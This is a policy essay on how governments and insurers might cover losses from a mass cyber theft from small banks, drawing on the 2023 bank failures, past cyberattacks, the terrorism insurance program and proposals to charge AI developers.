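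California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. The FDIC at first followed its ordinary procedure. It told insured depositors they would have their money by Monday, and uninsured depositors they would get part of theirs within a week and a claim for the rest, to be paid from the sale of the bank's assets. Most of the deposits were uninsured, and the ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion. Companies with money there didn't know whether they could pay their staff, and uninsured depositors at other banks began to withdraw their money.

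New York regulators closed Signature Bank on Sunday, March 12. That day, both boards voted for the exception, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting President Joe Biden, and the government announced that every depositor at the two banks would have access to all their money on Monday morning. The two banks had about $231 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. Shareholders and some of the banks' lenders got no protection.

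The Federal Reserve announced a lending program the same evening, under its power to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances", which needs the Treasury secretary's approval. Banks could borrow for up to a year against Treasury bonds and similar securities. The Fed valued the bonds at what they would pay at maturity, which was new. A bank with a bond that would pay $100 in a few years but would sell for only $85 that day could borrow $100. The Treasury pledged $25 billion against losses. Borrowing peaked at about $168 billion in January 2024, partly because banks could earn more by leaving the money at the Fed than they paid for the loan. The Fed raised the rate, stopped making new loans in March 2024, and recovered all the money it had lent.

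### Who paid for March 2023

The FDIC charged the banks with the most uninsured deposits, because they had gained most from stopping the run. The charge was 0.0336 percent a quarter for eight quarters on each banking group's uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A group with $25 billion of uninsured deposits paid 0.0336 percent of $20 billion, or $6.7 million a quarter, about $54 million in total.

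The FDIC first expected to need $16.3 billion. Its estimate rose to $19.2 billion by March 2024, then fell to $16.7 billion as it sold the two banks' assets. *Interim Final Rule to Amend Special Assessment Collection* (Hill, 2025) explains that the FDIC reduced the eighth and last payment, due in the first quarter of 2026, so that banks would pay neither too much nor too little. The government had accepted the loss in one weekend, but sharing it among banks took about three years, during which the insurance fund carried it.

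The exception would suit the test case fairly well. In the costliest version, 400 banks with $1 billion of assets each fail, leaving deposits $79 billion short. If a fifth of the deposits were uninsured, their share of the shortfall would be $15.8 billion, slightly less than the exception cost in 2023. The insurance fund would bear the other $63.2 billion with or without the exception. Under the 2023 formula, large banks would pay the $15.8 billion and the small banks in the test case would pay nothing.

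Whether officials would use the exception depends mainly on how many banks failed at once. When the First National Bank of Lindsay, a small Oklahoma bank, failed in October 2024 after its regulator found signs of fraud, nobody invoked the exception, and customers at first got only half of their uninsured money. Officials could easily justify using it after a theft that closed 400 banks, but might struggle to after one that closed a dozen, even though each victim could lose the same amount.

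### Two cyberattacks

Governments have already stepped in after cyberattacks on companies outside banking. On February 21, 2024, hackers used ransomware to lock the systems of Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that passed medical claims between American doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth shut them down, and thousands of providers stopped getting paid.

On March 9 the agency that runs Medicare offered to pay affected providers up to 30 days of their usual claims in advance. It paid out about $3.3 billion, which it recovered by withholding payments on later claims over the following 90 days. It had recovered more than 96 percent when it closed the program in July. UnitedHealth separately lent providers about $9 billion without interest, and in 2025 some small practices complained that it was pressing them hard to repay. The government did not compensate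 providers for their staff time or borrowing costs.

Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025 and made no cars for about five weeks. On September 28 the government said it would guarantee a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion (about $2 billion), which the company would repay over five years. The government used an existing scheme for exporters, so Parliament didn't have to pass a law. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an industry-funded body that assesses cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations. The guarantee helped the carmaker keep paying its suppliers, but it didn't compensate the company or its suppliers for their losses.

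Both governments were helping victims whose income was delayed. Insurers still owed the doctors for their patients, and people still wanted to buy the cars, so a loan could cover the victims' expenses until the money arrived. A bank emptied by thieves would have no delayed income coming to replace the stolen money.

### Why a theft needs a different kind of help

After refunding a $102 million theft, the $1 billion bank from earlier sections has $898 million of assets and $900 million of debts.

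| Help from the government | Assets | Debts | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $898 million | $900 million | −$2 million |
| A loan of $100 million | $998 million | $1,000 million | −$2 million |
| A guarantee of all its deposits | $898 million | $900 million | −$2 million |
| Purchase of $50 million of new shares | $948 million | $900 million | $48 million |
| A grant of $102 million | $1,000 million | $900 million | $100 million |

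The loan lets the bank meet withdrawals and the guarantee persuades depositors to stay, but neither makes the bank less insolvent. The Fed's 2023 program worked because the banks' losses would reverse with time. A bond worth $85 today will pay $100 if the bank can hold it to maturity, but waiting does not recover a stolen deposit.

Buying shares falls somewhere in between. If the government bought $48 million of shares, the bank would have capital of about 5 percent of its assets and could stay open, but it would have to use its profits to buy the government out. If it earned $9 million a year, about the average for a community bank, and paid a 5 percent dividend on the government's shares, this would take about seven years, which might be acceptable. But the average loss in the test case, $212.5 million, equals more than 23 years of such profits, and no sensible investor would expect to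 get that back.

So covering a large theft from small banks takes either a grant or a rule that spreads the loss among people who can bear it. U.S. deposit insurance already does this, but only when a bank fails. Closing 400 banks would add to the loss, because the FDIC would have to sell their loans in a hurry. That is a problem even if, as one could reasonably argue, deposit insurance should protect only depositors and the owners of a robbed bank have no claim on anybody.

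### Which help would need a vote in Congress

Robbed consumers at solvent banks mostly don't need a rescue, because Regulation E makes the bank refund them. The gaps are elsewhere.

| Who needs help | Existing federal power | Needs a new vote? |
|---|---|---|
| A solvent bank without the cash for its refunds | Federal Reserve loans against collateral | No |
| Uninsured depositors at a failed bank | The systemic risk exception | No |
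| Uninsured depositors at banks that are still open | An FDIC guarantee of solvent banks' debts | Yes, to approve the maximum amount |
| An open bank whose refunds have used up most of its capital | None | Yes |
| A business that loses its claim against a solvent bank | None | Yes |
| Brokerage customers after SIPC's money runs out | None beyond SIPC's $2.5 billion Treasury loan | Yes |
| Depositors, if losses exceed what the FDIC can borrow | None | Yes |

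No federal agency could repay the $5 billion that business customers lose in the earlier example. In 2021 Congress set aside $100 million to respond to major cyber incidents, but that money pays for technical help.

The government has fewer emergency powers than it had in 2008, because Congress tends to take some away after each crisis. It barred the Treasury from guaranteeing money market funds again, confined the systemic risk exception to failed banks, and stopped the Fed from designing emergency programs for single companies. The Fed also can't make emergency loans to insolvent borrowers, and it has to take enough collateral to protect taxpayers. But these limits haven't made much difference so far. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Fed responded aggressively to both the pandemic and the 2023 bank failures.

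The guarantee for banks that are still open could be the most important power in the table, because a run would spread to banks that had not been robbed. The FDIC can offer it only after two-thirds of each board agrees that lenders have stopped supplying money to the financial system, and Congress must then approve the amount by joint resolution. It is unclear whether the power covers ordinary deposits. In March 2020 Congress specifically authorized the FDIC to guarantee businesses' checking accounts until the end of that year, but the FDIC never used that authority.

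### How fast Congress could act

Robbed banks would owe their customers provisional credit within about two weeks. Congress passed its 2001 rescue in 11 days, but its 2008 rescue took longer than two weeks. Payments would also take time after a law passed.

The politics of a rescue after a mass theft might resemble those of 2001 or 2008. The victims would be ordinary depositors, perhaps robbed by foreign criminals, so a rescue would easily win as many votes as in 2001. But most of the money would go to banks, because they owe the refunds, and members of Congress who voted against a bank bailout in 2008 would hear the same complaints from their constituents. A bill that paid customers directly would probably be more popular than one that repaid banks, even if it cost the same.

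Congress has given companies money outright when the cause of their losses was plainly beyond their control. During the pandemic it provided $63 billion to help airlines and related businesses pay their staff, of which the Treasury distributed $59 billion, according to CBO's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses*. The test case would need a similar amount. But if the thief got in through a known flaw, Congress would certainly ask which banks had failed to install the fix.

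### The moral hazard objection

The standard objection to rescues is moral hazard, which means that people who expect protection from losses take more risks. Roosevelt raised it before he was president, warning in a 1932 letter to a newspaper that deposit insurance "would lead to laxity in bank management", as quoted in Financial History (2024). The thrifts proved him partly right. Many had no capital left to lose, and they could raise money for one more gamble because their insured depositors didn't care about the risk.

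The objection applies to thefts as well. If banks expect the government to cover a mass theft, they have less reason to pay for security or hold extra capital. Companies with large balances stop checking whether their bank is safe, and everybody buys less insurance. Critics of the Jaguar Land Rover guarantee raised the insurance problem, because the company reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was hacked.

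Defenders of rescuing uninsured depositors usually argue that a depositor can't prevent a theft. A plumbing company can't inspect the code of its bank's software supplier, and the bank's own managers usually can't either, so making the company lose its payroll money would do almost nothing for security. The case for leaving uninsured depositors exposed is that they will watch their banks and leave the reckless ones. It was never very realistic to expect this of most small firms, even for losses on loans and bonds, where they could read the bank's published accounts.

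That reply works for customers but not for the banks' owners or software companies, who can help prevent a theft. A rescue could protect customers and still preserve most of the incentives for owners and software companies to prevent one. Shareholders should lose their capital first, as they did in 2023, and the government should get shares in any bank it keeps open. It should also take over customers' claims against the software company, though the company may be worth only a small fraction of an $85 billion loss.

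A harder problem is that the government rescues banks when many are in trouble together but lets a single small bank fail, a pattern economists call "too many to fail". A bank robbed through software that 400 others use can expect help, while one robbed through unusual software, like the one in Oklahoma that failed alone, probably can't. This gives every small bank a reason to rent the same software as its neighbors, which makes a correlated theft possible. Charging shareholders afterwards doesn't remove that incentive, because a bank that shares its neighbors' flaw is still better off than one that fails by itself. Regulators would have to make the popular software more expensive to rely on before the theft, for example by requiring banks that use it to hold more capital.

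## A standing federal backstop for cyber losses

Congress could set the terms of a rescue before one is needed. The usual model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. After September 11, 2001, insurers generally stopped covering terrorism because they thought the possible losses were too high for the premiums they could charge. Congress passed the act in November 2002. It requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, though nobody has to buy it, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses from a large attack, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. The program has never paid a claim.

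### How the terrorism program works

No federal money moves until the Treasury secretary certifies that an attack was an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a GAO statement for a House hearing, set out the main tests:

- The attack must be violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
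- It must be part of an effort to coerce the American public or government, or to influence policy.
- The damage must occur in the United States or in a few specified places outside it.

The attack must also cause more than $5 million of property and casualty losses. Once the secretary has certified it, these terms apply.

| Term | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million |
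| Insurer's deductible | 20 percent of its premiums in eligible lines of insurance the year before |
| Federal share | 80 percent of the insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Annual cap | $100 billion of insured losses, beyond which neither the government nor insurers pay |
| Recovery from policyholders | Surcharges on commercial insurance, which in most cases must raise 140 percent of what the government has to recover |
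| Expiry | End of 2027 |

Suppose an insurer collected $3 billion of eligible premiums last year, and a certified attack leaves it with $1.6 billion of claims. Its deductible is $600 million. The government pays 80 percent of the remaining $1 billion, or $800 million. The insurer pays the deductible plus the other $200 million, for a total of $800 million.

Now suppose that claims on all insurers total $10 billion and the government pays $4 billion of them. The Treasury must recover its money if insurers' own losses are below a set amount, which was about $53 billion in 2025. Insurers bore only $6 billion, so the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the full $4 billion, or $5.6 billion, from commercial policyholders across the country. A bakery unaffected by the attack would pay a little more for its insurance for a few years. If insurers' own losses exceed the set amount, the Treasury may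 choose whether to recover its money.

Both houses of Congress have voted to extend the federal terrorism insurance program to 2034. The House passed its bill on June 29, 2026, and the Senate passed a different one by unanimous consent on September 28, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). On December 7, the House majority leader's schedule listed another terrorism insurance vote for that week, according to Newsroom America.

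The debate has mostly been about the program's length and size. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes the House bill as largely similar in structure to the 2019 renewal. The bill would raise the $5 million minimum to $10 million in 2029 and give the Treasury deadlines for certifying an attack. An amendment proposed in committee would have cut the extension to five years and raised the loss threshold to $250 million. None of these changes would make it easier to certify a cyberattack.

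### Would the test case qualify?

The test case would probably fail on intent. Thieves who want money aren't trying to coerce anybody, and Naamane cites ransomware as an attack that may have only a financial motive. The theft would probably still fail the test if the thieves worked for North Korea, which steals to fund itself. If they also published a demand that the United States lift sanctions, the theft might qualify, even though the banks' losses would be the same.

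The other tests are easier to meet. Emptying 400 banks is arguably dangerous to infrastructure, since federal policy counts financial services as critical infrastructure, and most of the damage would be in the United States. A Treasury secretary who wanted to help could try to interpret the intent test broadly, and the act bars courts from reviewing the decision.

Certification wouldn't help the banks much, though, because the act doesn't cover fidelity bonds or burglary and theft insurance. Bankers' bonds, which would pay for nearly all of the insured theft, are therefore outside the program. The act does cover commercial property, general liability and workers' compensation insurance, among other lines, and it can cover cyber policies. The Treasury confirmed that cyber policies can qualify in guidance in 2016 and wrote it into its rules in 2021, but a cyber policy written as professional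 liability insurance is still excluded.

The act also covers only insured losses. Terrorism cover under an eligible policy can't differ materially from the policy's other terms, so a low limit for widespread events would still apply after certification. Customers can decline terrorism cover, and only 56 percent of those with eligible cyber policies bought it in 2020, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022).

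Suppose each of the 400 banks has a $10 million cyber claim for investigators, notices and lost income, and 56 percent of them bought terrorism cover. The eligible claims total $2.24 billion, so ten insurers sharing them equally would owe $224 million each. A large insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums would have a $1 billion deductible, because the deductible is based on premiums for all eligible lines, not just cyber, and it would get nothing from the government. A specialist with $500 million of premiums would have a $100 million deductible and get about $99 million back. Even if all ten were specialists, the Treasury would pay about $1 billion after a $100 billion theft.

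### Four years of study

In 2022, the GAO concluded that private insurance and the federal terrorism insurance program had limited ability to cover a catastrophic cyberattack. It asked the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to jointly tell Congress whether the risk warranted a federal insurance response. Both agreed.

They still hadn't finished in April 2026. The Treasury asked for public comments in September 2022 and got 55 responses. In March 2024 it completed an initial assessment and concluded that it should explore what form a federal response might take. It held a conference that May. In March 2026 it asked for comments again, this time on how the terrorism program might encourage companies to insure against cyber terrorism. The GAO says the Treasury hasn't given it a completion date.

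The U.S. Treasury's June 2026 *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* has a chapter on cyber losses. The report models three cyber events, all of them disruptions rather than thefts: a ransomware attack on an email provider, a ransomware attack on an operating system, and the mass revocation of the digital certificates that computers use to check a website's identity.

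### A program designed for cyberattacks

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, made the fullest recent case for a separate program in its May comments to the Treasury. It argues that the terrorism program is a poor fit because it was a response to insurers no longer selling terrorism cover in 2002. Cyber insurers still sell cover, but their losses are correlated, so they have to hold more capital for each policy and therefore sell less cover at higher prices. Reinsurers have the same problem, and the foundation thinks AI is making it worse.

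It proposes a program that would cover only the risks that insurers already cover. The government would start paying once total insured losses passed a set amount, whoever the attackers were. Insurers would keep a share of the losses, the law would cap the government's total payments, and the government would recover its costs from the industry afterwards.

The insurer from the earlier section covers 100 banks for $25 million each, collects $40 million a year in premiums, and would owe $2.5 billion after a mass theft. If the government paid 80 percent of everything above the first $200 million, the insurer would owe $660 million. That is still more than 16 years of premiums, so it would need reinsurance or plenty of other business, but a large insurer could plan for a loss of that size.

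At today's limits, the program would do little for the test case, since insurers would pay about $10 billion of the $85 billion stolen from banks with or without it. To help, it would have to include banks' bonds and lead banks to buy far more cover. With a $150 million limit, the $1 billion bank would bear $62.5 million of the average loss and keep about 4 percent capital, enough to stay open. At the price assumed earlier, $400,000 for $25 million, that limit would cost $2.4 million a year, more than a quarter of a typical community bank's profit. The upper layers of cover usually cost less per dollar, and federal support should lower the price further, but many small banks still wouldn't buy that much cover unless regulators made them.

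The foundation's evidence that the market has failed is weaker than its explanation of why insurers are cautious. The foundation compares about $3 billion of American cyber claims in 2023 with a government estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Much of that cost, such as stolen trade secrets, is hard to insure. A shortage of cover should push prices up, but cyber insurance prices have fallen for four years in a row. Companies may not want to buy much more cover.

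### What a standing program would improve

A standing program could act faster than Congress, depending on its trigger. Under the House bill, the Treasury would have 30 days to announce that it was considering certification and another 90 to decide. That could take four months, while Regulation E gives banks two weeks. A program triggered by the size of the losses could avoid most of this delay. The insurer would pay the bank under an ordinary policy, and the government would settle with the insurer later.

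Clear terms would help even before any money arrived. If the law covered a theft regardless of who committed it, the insurer would have fewer grounds to dispute a claim. The bank could then more easily count the expected payment towards its capital, and regulators would have less reason to close it while it waited.

Congress could also tie federal help to cybersecurity requirements, as Naamane suggests, to reduce moral hazard. In the test case, the requirements would have to cover the software company as well as the banks. One way would be to insure thefts through a shared system only if outside experts had tested that system.

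### The objections

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies itself provides some evidence for the moral hazard objection. It says that insurance hasn't made companies much more secure. Insurers rely mainly on what customers say about their own defenses, and rarely hold them to it when they file claims. Small companies get the lightest checks. One questionnaire described by GAO had as few as four questions. An insurer that passes most of a large loss to the government has even less reason to check customers' defenses. The insurer's deductible and its 20 percent share preserve some incentive to check, and Congress could make both larger.

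Critics also worry that federal cover crowds out private cover. The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance, and no private reinsurer can compete with that. Congress described it as a transitional program that would give private insurers time to build capacity, but if the renewal becomes law, the transition will have lasted 32 years. But Congress has gradually raised insurers' deductible from 7 to 20 percent and the loss threshold from $5 million to $200 million, and Naamane reports that the market adjusted. The program seems to have shrunk but remained necessary. An up-front premium would reduce the crowding out and give the Treasury some money before the first theft.

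The hardest question is what should trigger the payments. Each of the obvious answers produces some odd results in the test case.

| Trigger | If North Korea did it | If ordinary criminals did it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to coerce, as in the terrorism program | Probably no payment | No payment |
| An attack by a foreign state | Payment, once the government has proved it | No payment |
| Insured losses above $5 billion | Payment if the banks had $25 million limits, but not if they had $10 million limits | The same |
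| The Treasury secretary's judgment | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The loss trigger looks best because it doesn't depend on who the thieves were. But the backstop would pay only if enough victims had bought insurance, and $10 million limits would produce just $4 billion of claims. The law would also have to define what counts as one event. If thieves used a flaw in March and others copied them in May, insurers would want to combine the losses and the Treasury would want to count them separately. Counting all cyber losses in a calendar year would avoid that argument, but the government would also pay for ordinary bad years.

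### Charging AI developers

Most proposals for a backstop would recover the money from insurers and their customers. The money could also come from the companies that build AI models, through lawsuits or payments into a fund.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts hold developers of the most advanced models liable for some harms even if they hadn't been careless. If a case involving modest harm showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, courts could award extra damages for that risk, since nobody could collect after the catastrophe itself. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under product liability law.

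Holding developers liable is attractive because they can reduce the risk. They decide when to release a model and how closely to watch its users. But a bank would have to show which model the thieves had used, which could be impossible if they ran a copy on their own computers. A developer would also argue that criminals caused the loss by misusing a general-purpose tool and that the flaw was in someone else's software. That defense is strong, but it would be weaker if the developer had ignored signs that its customers were robbing banks.

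With a fund, nobody has to prove which model was used. In 2024, the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure developers against losses too large for private insurers, make the coverage compulsory and charge each developer according to its risk. The United States already insures nuclear power partly this way. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor must contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion.

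If ten AI developers had to cover the $85 billion stolen from banks in the same way, each would pay $8.5 billion. Some could afford that, but the smaller ones would fail. Collecting the money in advance through a levy of $1 billion a year would take 85 years. Foreign developers and those who publish their models for anyone to download might pay nothing, even if the thieves had used their models. A levy would also raise the price of the tools that banks use to find flaws in their own systems. It would make more sense as one contribution to a cyber backstop, perhaps covering part of the government's share, than as a way to pay for the whole theft.
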